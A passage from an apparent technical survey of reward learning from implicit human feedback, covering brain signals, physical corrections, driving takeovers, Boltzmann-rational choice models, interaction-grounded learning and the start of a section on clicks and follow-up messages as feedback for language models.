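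The 2025 experiment is the hardest to interpret. Its 12 participants had watched a different robot, years before anyone trained the simulated arm. Their replayed brain responses can carry information about the arm's movements only if the software selects recordings using some definition of a mistake, and that definition is already a programmed reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a learner can tolerate a noisy detector, but weak evidence that people's reactions to this arm would have taught it to keep its distance from obstacles.

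### Slower signals from blood oxygen

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures brain activity indirectly. A headband shines infrared light into the forehead and records how much returns, which depends on the oxygen in the blood. Active brain regions draw in more oxygen-rich blood, but this takes time, so the signal lags by 5 to 7 seconds. However, the headband tolerates movement better than an EEG cap.

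In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded brain signals from 25 people while they watched or steered a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. They trained classifiers on the signals but did not train an agent. The classifiers distinguished good from poor performance with an average F1 score of 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With three levels of performance, the score was 0.46, compared with 0.33. For people not in the training data, the two-level score fell to about 0.49, and fine-tuning on a fifth of the new person's data raised it only to about 0.55. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) reports similar difficulty applying classifiers to new people and new tasks.

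Part of this drop could come from the test method. Each reading covered 5 to 7 seconds and the next began only 1 or 2 seconds later, so neighbouring readings shared most of their data. If some neighbours went into the training set and others into the test set, the scores for familiar people would be too high.

The delay makes credit assignment harder than it is with a late button press. A robot that chooses five actions a second will take another 25 to 35 actions before the response to one of them arrives, and that response blends with the responses to nearby actions. A four-second reading covers 20 actions, so if one was a mistake and the robot spreads the blame evenly, the mistake gets 5% of it. This problem doesn't arise in the recordings of people watching an agent, because once the agent started to fail, it kept failing until the end of the episode, so one label fitted everything from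 that point on. A household robot that knocks a vase once and then dusts properly would be much harder to correct.

Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used recordings of 21 people to train a simulated arm. They tried three ways of using the decoded signal. Adjusting the agent's Q-values clearly improved learning, changing which experiences it replayed helped a little, and adjusting the reward made almost no difference. They think adjusting Q-values worked best because Q-values affect the policy most directly. When they deliberately corrupted the decoded signal, the gains shrank, so the improvement depended on the decoder's output for each action. But they trained the decoder on data from all the participants, so it is unclear whether the method would work for somebody new. They also trained it to predict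 how close the arm came to a near-optimal policy, and the people watching may have judged the arm differently.

### Practical limits

Iturrate and colleagues' calibration took 25 minutes on average and up to 45, which is a long delay before a robot can start learning. Some newer methods calibrate without labelled mistakes. Participants also had to limit blinks and eye movements to rest periods. Kim and colleagues excluded one participant whose cap slipped when they moved during a break. All 13 studies reviewed in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* took place in laboratories.

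Tired or bored people cause a less visible problem, because a system that gives +1 whenever it detects no error will treat someone who has stopped watching as approving of everything. Some of the fNIRS participants called watching the agents "boring".

Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, kept driving simulator sessions to about six minutes to limit fatigue, but still excluded 12 of their 32 participants because of motion sickness or lack of engagement. Their system needs EEG only at the start, to train a neural network that predicts from the view of the road whether a driver's brain would respond strongly. The car's reward goes down when the network predicts a strong response. Adding this prediction helped the simulated car avoid collisions. Like predicted gaze, however, it contains no information about the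 person now in the car. The recorded responses also followed sudden braking by the vehicle in front, so they mark events that demand attention, whoever caused them.

### Laws on neural data

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a maker of EEG headsets, to delete the brain data of a former senator. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology.

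In the United States, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed protections in 2025. Colorado's House Bill 24-1058 requires companies to ask for consent, but it covers neural data only if somebody uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person. A robot that turned its owner's EEG into rewards and did nothing else with it might fall outside the law. California's Senate Bill 1223 has no such condition and gives people a right to limit how companies use the data. It covers measurements of the nervous system but not anything inferred from other information, so it would protect an owner's EEG but not a brain response that software had predicted from a camera image.

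## Corrections, interventions and one model for every signal

Software has to decode a facial expression or a brain signal before a robot can learn from it. When someone pushes a robot's arm aside or takes the wheel of a car, the machine measures the response directly, and the hard part is working out what the person wanted.

### From a push to an objective

Suppose a robot carrying a mug to a table holds it so high that a fall would break it, so its owner pushes the arm down. Robots traditionally treat such a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way, then returns to its planned path when the owner lets go, so the owner has to keep pushing until the mug reaches the table. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that the push is evidence that the robot's objective is wrong, and that the robot should correct the objective while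 it is still moving.

Their robot scores a path by a weighted sum of features, such as speed and height above the table. If $\Phi(\tau)$ lists the total of each feature along a path $\tau$, and $\theta$ lists the weights, the score is $\theta \cdot \Phi(\tau)$. The robot learns in four steps:

1. It plans the path $\tau_R$ that scores best under its current weights.
2. When the person pushes, it spreads the push smoothly along that path. It treats the bent path, $\tau_H$, as the one the person wanted.
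3. It shifts the weights towards the features of the bent path:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\left[\Phi(\tau_H) - \Phi(\tau_R)\right]$$

4. It plans again with the new weights and carries on.

If the planned path has a total height of 10, the bent path has 7 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the weight on height falls by 0.3 and the robot carries the mug lower. But if the push also changes the mug's distance from a laptop by bringing it closer, the weight on that distance changes too, even though the owner may not have noticed the laptop. The method also assumes that every push is deliberate, so an accidental bump will change the objective.

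Ten people with technical backgrounds tried the method on a real robot arm. They had to make the arm keep a cup upright, carry it closer to the table, or steer it away from a laptop. The learning arm needed significantly less force and pushing time than an arm that returned to its old path, and it did the tasks better. On a seven-point scale, ratings of how well the robot understood the person rose from 1.7 to 5.1. But participants found the learning arm no easier to predict, and one thought that a hard enough push made it "fall into another mode".

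The corrections in this experiment were easy to interpret because Bajcsy and colleagues chose the objectives and showed them to participants, and the robot considered only two features in each task, speed and the one it had wrong. In a home, the same push could be meant to correct the mug's height, its tilt or its distance from the owner's elbow. Mehta and Losey use no preset features and train a reward model from scratch by comparing the person's correction with nearby alternatives. They learn from demonstrations and preferences in the same way.

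### Taking the wheel

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, studied an expert who watches a car drive itself and takes over when it drives badly. They call the expert's steering explicit feedback because it shows the car what to do. The expert's choice of when to take over, and when not to, is implicit feedback.

The method learns a cost, $Q(s,a)$, for each action in each situation. It divides every drive into parts and places a different constraint on each part.

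| Part of the drive | Assumption | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The expert lets the car drive | The action is good enough | $Q(s,a) \le B$ |
| The last stretch before a takeover | The action is bad | $Q(s,a) > B$ |
| The expert steers | The action is the best available | $Q(s,a) < Q(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$ |

The threshold $B$ separates tolerable driving from bad driving, so when the expert does nothing, the car learns only that its driving was tolerable, not that it chose the best action.

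A takeover comes after the mistake that prompted it, so researchers have to choose how many of the preceding steps to treat as mistakes. Spencer and colleagues chose the last 15, about 3 metres of driving, because the car planned that far ahead.

Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a real one-tenth-scale car at a sharp right turn. A car that only copied demonstrations still crashed after training on 1,680 steps of expert driving. The new method learned to avoid collisions with 311 steps of expert control. HG-DAgger, which copies the expert's steering during takeovers but ignores when they happen, needed only 223 steps, but its car wove from side to side, and its steering was about 60% jerkier than with the new method. Spencer's team explains that HG-DAgger learned mostly from sharp recoveries, while the new method also learned from smooth stretches of driving where the expert did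 not intervene.

In simulation, an expert who intervened too readily slowed learning by preventing informative mistakes, and one who rarely intervened gave the car too little to learn from. The method depends on consistent interventions, and the expert at the real track had instructions to intervene as consistently as possible.

The timing of takeovers can also show which parts of a task are difficult. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) reports that people tend to take over when a robot struggles to enter a bottleneck, a narrow step the task must pass through, and hand back control afterwards. Its algorithm uses the takeover as an implicit reward signal, giving some moments more weight than others in training.

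### Every signal as a choice

These methods each have their own rule for a push or a takeover. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one rule for nearly all signals, which is to treat each as a choice from a set of options. The robot needs to know the options, $\mathcal{C}$, and needs a grounding function, $\psi$, which translates each option into robot behaviour. It then assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better options more often:

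$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\,b\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\,b\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward the person cares about, and $b$ is how reliably they choose by it. They choose at random when $b = 0$ and almost always take the best option when $b$ is very large. The formula for comparisons in RLHF is the case with two options and $b = 1$. Drift-diffusion models give the same choice probabilities for two options, with the height of the barrier corresponding to $b$.

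| Signal | Options | What the signal stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two outputs on show | The output the person picked |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path they showed |
| Push | Every push they could have given | The robot's path, bent by that push |
| Stopping the robot | Stop it or do nothing | The path so far, then standing still |
| Doing nothing | Stop it or do nothing | The whole planned path |
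| Reward | Reward or punish | What the robot did |
| Punishment | Reward or punish | What the person had expected it to do |
| Instruction | Every instruction they could have given | Any path that fits the instruction |

The entry for punishment reflects the evidence behind COACH that people judge an agent against their expectations. The entry for instructions explains why a robot told to keep out of the water should not just stand still, even though that would satisfy the instruction. A person who wanted the robot to stand still would have worded the instruction differently.

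Jeon and colleagues also justify this formula. Suppose the only thing known about a person is how far, on average, their choices fall short of the best reward. Of all the probability distributions that fit this fact, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. This makes it a reasonable default, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

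A shared formula lets a robot combine a demonstration, two pushes and a stop by multiplying their probabilities, if the signals are independent given the reward. The robot can also learn from the person's choice of signal. For example, hitting the stop button instead of nudging the arm suggests that a nudge would not have been enough. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still uses this formula to describe its six kinds of feedback.

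### A person who doesn't press stop

Suppose a household robot shows its owner a plan that is worth either +1 or −2 to the owner, and the robot assigns the two values equal probability. Stopping the robot is worth 0. The owner watches and does not stop it.

With $b = 1$, the owner would let a good plan continue with probability $e^{1}/(e^{1}+1)$, or 73%, and a bad one with probability $e^{-2}/(e^{-2}+1)$, or 12%. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief that the plan is good rises from 50% to

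$$\frac{0.73}{0.73 + 0.12} \approx 86\%$$

An inattentive owner with $b = 0.2$ would let a good plan continue 55% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. The same inaction then raises the belief only to about 58%. As with trainers who withhold ratings, the evidence is weak when the two rates are close.

The difference can change what the robot should do. At 86%, the plan is worth about +0.6 on average, so the robot should continue. At 58%, it is worth about −0.3 because the possible loss is twice the possible gain, so the robot should stop by itself or ask, even though the owner's inaction made the plan look better.

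### Preferences left in the room

A robot can apply the same reasoning to choices people made before it arrived. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot whose owner, Alice, tells it to go to a door but forgets to mention a vase in its path. Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been avoiding it.

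Their algorithm considers what Alice might have done before the robot arrived. If $s_0$ is the room as the robot finds it and $\theta$ describes what Alice cares about, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in that room:

$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} P(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

It then looks for the $\theta$ that makes the observed state of the room most probable. Suppose a careful person would have left the vase intact with probability 95%, and an indifferent one with probability 10%. Seeing the vase intact then raises the probability that Alice is careful from 50% to about 90%.

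The table compares this robot with one that only follows its instructions and one that also tries to keep everything as it was. "Yes" means the robot did what Alice wanted.

| Test | Instructions only | Instructions and a penalty for change | Instructions and inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | No | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | No | No | Yes |
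| Pick apples without being told to | No | No | Yes |
| Replace a train's battery without being told to | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase that was far from Alice's route | No | Yes | No |

The robot that penalised change broke the train at once to keep it in the same place. The inferring robot picked apples because it found some in a basket that had once been empty.

The robot broke the faraway vase because Alice would have left that vase intact whether or not she cared about it. In that test, the robot knew where Alice had started. If it had been unsure, it would also have considered routes on which she could have broken the vase. Shah and colleagues tested the idea only in small artificial worlds, where they gave the robot the relevant features and told it how the world worked. In a real house, a robot would have to know whether the owner arranged the shoes by the door or just dropped them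 there.

### Choosing the options and setting b

Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may be wrong about a person's options when it cannot observe them. If the stop button is in another room, the owner's only option is to do nothing, so their inaction should leave the robot's belief at 50%. A robot that assumes the button is within reach, and that $b = 1$, will still raise its belief to 86%.

Researchers who use the same formula can still assume that the same signal was chosen from different options. Jeon and colleagues assume that a person who stops a robot chooses between stopping it and doing nothing. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, assume that the person can see the whole plan and chooses the best moment to stop it. Suppose an owner reacts late and stops the arm 10 cm from a vase. Under the first assumption,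 the robot learns that stopping there was better than continuing. Under the second, it also learns that stopping at 10 cm was better than stopping at 20 cm, although the owner would have preferred 20.

Ghosal and colleagues studied what happens when a robot has the wrong value of $b$. Researchers often set it to 1 for every kind of feedback, although answering a comparison may be much easier than giving a demonstration. In simulated grid worlds, overestimating $b$ did more harm than underestimating it. If people never make mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations for their choices at any value of $b$, so a low value mostly makes the robot somewhat less confident. If they do make mistakes, a high value leads the robot to treat each one as strong evidence against the true reward. When somebody picks an option worth 2 less than the best one, the model gives that choice a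 probability of at most 14% at $b = 1$, but at most 0.005% at $b = 5$.

Repetition makes the problem worse. If the inattentive owner lets the same plan pass on three independent occasions, the robot should be 72% confident that the plan is good, but a robot that assumes $b = 1$ would be 99.6% confident.

Ghosal and colleagues propose calibration as a remedy. They tell people which reward to pursue, record their feedback, and choose the value of $b$ that makes this feedback most probable. In a study with seven people, they made demonstrations difficult by adding slippery controls. Fitting $b$ separately for each kind of feedback improved learning from demonstrations but made no clear difference for comparisons, which people already answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. The sample is small, and calibration would be hard for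 a household robot because its owner would have to pursue an assigned reward throughout the session.

Jeon and colleagues had found support for the common advice that a robot should start with demonstrations and use comparisons later for fine-tuning. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, however, comparisons were more informative from the start if $b$ was low. An unreliable demonstrator can go wrong in many uninformative ways, whereas a well-chosen comparison has only two options, and either choice is informative.

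### Errors that lean one way

A single number for reliability describes mistakes that vary randomly around the best choice, but many human errors consistently lean in one direction. For example, an owner who overestimates how easily vases fall will keep stopping safe plans, and the robot will infer that the owner dislikes having the arm near the vase. The robot cannot separate what the owner wants from what the owner wrongly believes, because the formula assumes that the person knows what each option leads to.

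Ghosal and colleagues simulated several such biases. Fitting $b$ helped when people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to extreme moments, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic. Even where it helped, a robot that knew the exact bias often did much better. With some strong biases, all the candidate rewards explained the behaviour about equally well, so choosing a better $b$ could not reveal the true reward.

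*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) makes the related argument that if the model cannot explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, it cannot be used to infer the correct reward from their behaviour. The paper's alternative assigns probabilities to whole policies instead of separate choices, so it can represent a person's habits and adapt to them within a short episode. It predicted human behaviour better in the paper's experiments, which did not test whether it also improves reward learning.

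Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue more broadly in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that models of feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic. A novice may give poor demonstrations but judge other people's well. A doctor may assess an AI system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant would, and anyone's motivation can change during a session. Their position paper has no experiments, and they concede that realistic models will probably make learning harder. They later worked with Metz on the taxonomy of feedback, whose formal description includes the person's knowledge and exhaustion.

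The formula can still be useful despite these criticisms. Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that a cautious, fitted $b$ is better than a default one even when the model is wrong. They give less support for using the formula to infer a precise reward.

### Inconsistent interventions

The same person can intervene at different times when shown the same robot failure. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 videos of a robot arm failing at 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

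GAINS, like an earlier method called RLIF, penalises whatever the robot did just before an intervention. If the operator reacts a second later, the penalty falls on a different action. RLIF learns an average return for each action, while GAINS learns a distribution of returns and compares possible actions by their worse outcomes.

Suppose one action returns +10 half the time and −1 otherwise, while another always returns +4. The first has the higher average, 4.5. If the robot averages only the worst 70% of outcomes, a threshold GAINS used, the first action scores about 2.1 and the second still scores 4, so the robot takes the second, which is less likely to make the operator step in.

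GAINS reached over 90% success on two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, within 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF did poorly at inserting the plug, probably because the operator could not see well enough to intervene at the right moment.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from handling inconsistency. Zhang and colleagues did not compare consistent operators with inconsistent ones. In a simulated box-arranging task, removing the preference for safer actions lowered the success rate by 13.4%. Removing a change to the training loss lowered it by 30.7%, but that change was meant to help the robot learn from rare successes and has little to do with when people intervene. In the simulations, people chose only when to intervene, and a trained program supplied the corrective movements. For the two tasks on which GAINS had its clearest lead, that program had been trained with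 GAINS.

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats an intervention as a judgement on the robot's preceding actions, without assuming that the person's own movements are optimal. The method learns a reference action from successful human control and ranks up to ten of the robot's last actions below it. On five real tasks, the robot reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of training. At ten actions a second, however, those ten actions cover only one second. An operator whose timing varies by more than three seconds may step in well after the mistake, and the robot would then lower its estimate of sound actions.

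## Learning what a signal means without labels

Many signals, unlike a stop button, have no agreed meaning. A new owner might click their tongue or say "hup" while a household robot works, and nobody has told the robot which sound means approval. Designers usually establish what signals mean in advance. They calibrate detectors of error-related potentials on mistakes they have marked themselves, and Cui and colleagues trained their reaction mapping on a game with known rewards. A robot can sometimes learn without this preparation by working out the task and the meaning of the signals together.

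*Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models* (Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2011) presents a system that starts with a few known signs. In simulation, the system learned a task and the meaning of new signs from a teacher whose way of giving feedback was noisy and unknown. *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that needs no known signs.

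### Trying out every possible task

Suppose the owner wants a mug in one of three positions. The robot tries them in order and receives signals A, B and B. It assumes that the owner is judging each position and that each signal has a fixed meaning. For each possible goal, it then labels the signals as that goal would require.

| Assumed goal | Position 1: signal A | Position 2: signal B | Position 3: signal B | Is B consistent? |
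|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Yes |
| Position 2 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | No |
| Position 3 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | No |

Only position 1 gives B a single meaning, so the robot learns where the mug belongs and also that A means approval.

This method fails when there are only two positions. If position 1 gets signal A and position 2 gets signal B, then either position 1 is right and A means approval, or position 2 is right and A means disapproval. Trying the positions again doesn't help, because the new signals fit both explanations too. With three positions, most are wrong, so the signal that occurs at most positions must mean disapproval.

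An action that is right whatever the goal can also break the symmetry. Grizou and colleagues give the example of an agent in a T-shaped corridor whose goal is at one end of the crossbar. If the agent only moves left and right along the bar, the feedback it receives can be interpreted in two opposite ways. If it only moves up and down the stem, it can learn what the signals mean, because up is right for either goal, but not which goal the person wants. By moving along both the stem and the bar, it can learn the signals' meanings and the goal.

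### Brain-computer control without calibration

Brain signals do not arrive as a clean A or B, so Grizou and colleagues replaced the consistency check with a statistical one:

1. For each possible task, the program labels every signal so far as "correct" or "incorrect", depending on whether the action before it suited that task.
2. It trains a classifier on all of these labelled signals except one, then checks how well the classifier predicts the one it left out. It repeats this for every signal.
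3. It scores the task by multiplying the results. If $e_i$ is the signal after action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and $\theta_{-i}$ is the classifier trained without it, the score of task $\xi$ is

$$P(D \mid \xi) \approx \prod_i p(e_i \mid s_i, a_i, \xi, \theta_{-i})$$

4. When one task scores at least nine times as high as every other, the program accepts it. It keeps that task's labels as the truth and starts on the next task with a working decoder.

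If the assumed task is wrong, some approving signals end up in the "incorrect" group and some disapproving ones in the "correct" group. The groups then overlap, and the classifier predicts badly. Neighbouring goals are hard to separate because most actions are either correct for both or incorrect for both.

The researchers tested this on a grid of 25 squares, any of which could be the goal. The feedback came from EEG recordings of people who had watched a device make correct and incorrect moves. In one run, with recordings that a calibrated classifier could decode with 80% accuracy, the program identified its first goal after 85 steps and its second after 134. The standard procedure used for comparison takes up to 400 steps to calibrate before it can start on any goal.

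With the clearest recordings, the program reached about 20 goals in 500 steps, and it always got the first one right. Systems with a separate calibration phase got the first goal right in 73% to 76% of runs. However, those systems never updated their classifiers after calibration, so part of the program's advantage may come from continuing to learn. With artificial signals that a classifier could decode less than 60% of the time, the program could not settle on a goal within 500 steps.

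The recorded signals also could not change in response to the new program. Grizou and colleagues point out that brain signals change with the length of a session and with how often the device makes mistakes. They had run an earlier version live for *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (2014). According to Grizou's thesis, *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*, the main restriction on the whole approach is that the robot must start with a limited set of possible tasks that includes the right one.

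### Interaction-grounded learning

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) removed the list of possible tasks. In each round, the agent sees a context $x$, takes an action $a$ and receives a feedback vector $y$, a row of numbers such as an EEG reading or the pixels of an image. Each round also has a reward $r$ of 0 or 1, which the agent never sees. For example, a person might think of the number 5 while the agent reads their brain activity. The agent then displays a 7, and the brain's response is the feedback.

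The agent learns a policy $\pi$ together with a decoder $\psi$, which converts feedback into an estimated reward between 0 and 1. Three assumptions make this possible. The feedback must contain information about the reward. For a given reward, the feedback must not depend on the context or the action, so every success produces the same kind of response. Random actions must usually fail.

Simply maximising the decoded reward would not work, because a decoder that calls everything a success would always win. Xie and colleagues instead maximise the difference between the decoded reward of the learned policy and that of a policy known to be bad, such as random choice. Under the second assumption, this difference is

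$$\big(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\psi(y) \mid r=1] - \mathbb{E}[\psi(y) \mid r=0]\big)$$

where $V$ is a policy's true average reward. The left factor measures how much better the policy is than random choice, and the right one measures how well the decoder separates success from failure. A decoder that calls everything a success now scores zero.

A good policy with a correct decoder makes both factors positive. But the worst policy with an upside-down decoder makes both negative, and their product is positive too. The third assumption decides between them. If one option in each round is right, the best scores are:

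| Number of options | Always right, correct decoder | Always wrong, upside-down decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The tie in the last row is the problem of the two mug positions again.

To test the method, Xie and colleagues had an agent name handwritten digits. The agent received an image of a handwritten 1 when it was right and an image of a 0 when it was wrong, but was not told which was better. After 60,000 random guesses, it had learned to name 82% of digits correctly. A learner given the actual reward reached 86%, and one given the correct answers reached 91%.

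A program could easily sort these feedback images into two piles without looking at the agent's actions. Xie and colleagues prove that such sorting is not enough in general. Suppose a right answer produces an image of a 3 and a wrong answer produces any of the other nine digits with equal probability. An agent that guesses at random is right 10% of the time, so all ten digits appear equally often, and this would be true whichever digit stood for success. The agent can learn that 3 means success only by relating the feedback to what it did in each context.

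Training often produced a decoder that swapped successes and failures. The researchers reversed any decoder that classified more than half of the random guesses as successes.

### Feedback that contains the action

A brain response to a displayed number reflects the number as well as whether it was right, which breaks the original method. In an example adapted from *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022), an agent has to display whichever of ten numbers a person is thinking of. The feedback is the number it displayed, or the next number up if it was right, with 1 following 10. An agent that always displays 1 gets a 1 back nine times in ten, compared with one time in ten for random choice. If the decoder treats 1 as success, this useless policy scores 0.8, the difference between those rates. The perfect policy scores zero with any decoder,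 because it gets every number back equally often, as random choice does.

Their solution is to learn a separate decoder for each action. Among the rounds in which the agent displayed a 7, the displayed number is always the same, so it cannot explain differences in the feedback. The algorithm looks for a prediction from the context and a reading of the feedback that agree in the real rounds but not when it shuffles the feedback between rounds. This divides the rounds into two groups, successes and failures, but doesn't show which is which. If displaying a 7 at random is usually wrong, the smaller group must be the successes.

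The researchers tried this on simulated brain scans of a person thinking of 7, 8 or 9, in which seeing a number and judging it affected the same brain region. The original method was right 33% of the time, which is chance level. The new one was right 89% of the time with 1% noise in the feedback, and 64% with 10% noise.

Separate decoders need a lot of data. On 271 classification datasets, the new method averaged 36% accuracy, compared with 58% for a learner that saw the reward, even though the feedback consisted only of the action and the reward side by side. On the 83 larger datasets, the gap was smaller, with accuracies of 50% and 58%.

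Noise can also hide the reward. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, kept the original assumptions but changed how the decoder learns. If $R_\psi$ is the decoded reward and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, they minimise

$$I(y;\, x,a \mid R_\psi) - \beta\, I(x,a;\, R_\psi)$$

The first term penalises a decoder if the feedback still carries information about the context or action after the decoded reward is known. The second favours decoded rewards that depend on the context and action, which makes it harder for the decoder to fit noise. In experiments, this method worked better than the original when feedback was noisy.

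### People who use signals differently

One person may share an article because they like it and another because it makes them angry. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) allows feedback to mean different things for different people, as long as each person reacts the same way to everything they like.

Their method infers which item caused a user's reaction. Suppose a site shows a user one of ten items at random, so each has a 10% chance of appearing. The method assumes that more than half of random choices leave the user indifferent. Learning that the user was indifferent can therefore at most double an item's probability, to 20%. If a share from this user makes it 60% likely that the item was one particular cat video, the share cannot signal indifference. It must express a stronger opinion, which could be good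 or bad.

Maghakian and colleagues found this ambiguity in data from an image recommendation service. A version that distinguished only between satisfied and unsatisfied users sometimes learned to elicit clearly negative reactions. Most people ignore most content, so strong dislike is about as rare as strong approval, and the rule that rare reactions are good does not separate the two.

They therefore distinguished satisfaction (+1), indifference (0) and dissatisfaction (−1), and gave the system one signal it could treat as definitely negative, such as a dislike. This signal doesn't have to accompany every bad experience, because the system learns from the marked cases which other strong reactions are probably negative. The recommender version still depends on a little feedback whose meaning is known.

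In tests on data from the image service, the version with two states drew 34% more dislikes than the service's existing system, which used a reward that engineers had designed by hand. The version with three states did about as well as the existing system, with no significant difference in clicks, likes or dislikes, although Maghakian and colleagues describe it as outperforming the hand-designed reward. Matching that system is still useful, because nobody had to decide how much a click or a like was worth. The three-state version also drew fewer dislikes, and slightly more clicks, than a system trained to maximise clicks.

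A simulation based on Facebook news posts used the "angry" reaction as the definitely negative signal. That choice is questionable for news, since a reader can be angry about an event and still glad that somebody reported it.

### Guarantees and longer interactions

Maghakian and colleagues did not prove that their method would learn. In *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) proved this for a version with two reward states. Their proof requires that the average success probability of the available actions be below one half and that the best action succeed often enough to stand out. For example, if ten actions succeed one time in ten on average, the best must succeed more than one time in nine.

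Their method also replaces the sharp threshold between "reward" and "no reward" with a gradual slope, so that a small error in an estimated probability cannot turn a 0 into a 1. The resulting estimates may be too low for other actions but are correct for the best one, so the best action still has the highest estimate. The proof bounds the total reward lost over $T$ rounds at roughly $T^{2/3}$. With a thousand times as many rounds, the bound on the average loss per round falls to a tenth.

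In their digit test, a right answer produced an image of the next digit up, and a wrong answer produced an image of the next digit down. A 5 therefore meant success if the agent had just seen a 4, but failure if it had just seen a 6. The agent reached 90.3% accuracy, compared with 89.4% when using a sharp threshold. This improvement is much smaller than the variation between their four runs, although they call it clear.

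The researchers also trained a language model to choose among five answers to a question, with written replies to the answers as its only feedback. A large model wrote one good answer, and a much smaller model wrote four bad ones. The large model also wrote the replies, and was instructed to act as a user who was satisfied with the good answer and dissatisfied with the others. The trained model's choices improved, but real users don't follow such instructions, and many don't say whether they are satisfied.

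All of these methods treat each choice separately. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to tasks with several steps and feedback only at the end, as when an assistant asks a question and then books a table. The agent first learns how to reach each possible final situation, then tries random actions there to find out what the feedback means.

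Some final situations are dead ends where every action is equally good or bad, such as when a chatbot can only reply that it doesn't know. Feedback cannot show how bad a dead end is compared with other situations, so the designer has to supply its value. The limit on the total loss is also looser, at roughly $T^{3/4}$. On about 3,700 two-step dialogues for booking restaurants and films, the average reward rose to 0.95 out of 1. A language model wrote the wrong options, which included vague questions and bookings with incorrect details.

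### Where real reactions break the assumptions

The recommender method and both methods with personalised guarantees assume that anyone who knows the person can read the reward perfectly from the feedback. The Robotaxi recordings showed that facial reactions do not meet this condition.

The original version works better with unclear feedback. Suppose an owner frowns after 10% of successes and 40% of failures. A decoder that treats a frown as failure then separates successes from failures by 0.3, instead of the 1 it would get from perfectly clear feedback. With ten options, the correct solution's score falls from 0.90 to 0.27, and the upside-down solution's falls from 0.10 to 0.03. The correct solution still scores higher, but the robot needs more data to find it.

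Another reason the original version fails on faces is that people react differently to different failures. An observer may wince at a crash and roll their eyes at a pointless detour. A reaction mapping that takes only the person's face as input has the same weakness.

Feedback in conversation is even harder to interpret, because a reply such as "No, the one in Texas" depends on the question, the answer and the person's way of speaking. The 2022 methods allow feedback to depend on the action or on the person, but not on both, and Maghakian and colleagues write that the problem becomes intractable if feedback can depend on both arbitrarily. Learning a separate decoder for each action does not help a chatbot, because it rarely gives the same answer twice.

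The assumption that random actions usually fail is reasonable for a robot choosing among many options, but a system that already works well does not choose its actions at random. If nearly all of its answers are good, complaints are the rare signal, and a rule that treats the rare signal as approval will reward the bad answers. Maghakian and colleagues reweight their data to imitate random choice, which works only if the system sometimes tries actions it would normally avoid.

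A signal's meaning also has to stay the same, but people show less facial reaction as they get used to a robot. Grizou and colleagues add that people may change their signals if they think a robot has misunderstood them.

A small amount of explicit feedback can remove the mirror-image problem, but not the others. In the two-position example, one press of a "wrong" button at position 1 shows that A means disapproval and that the mug belongs in position 2.

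## Clicks, edits and follow-up messages as feedback for language models

Companies that run chatbots record what people do after reading an answer, such as copying it, complaining, rephrasing the question or leaving. Search engines have collected similar records for years in the form of clicks, and search researchers have already worked out why a click does not always mean that someone prefers a page.

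### Why clicks depend on rank

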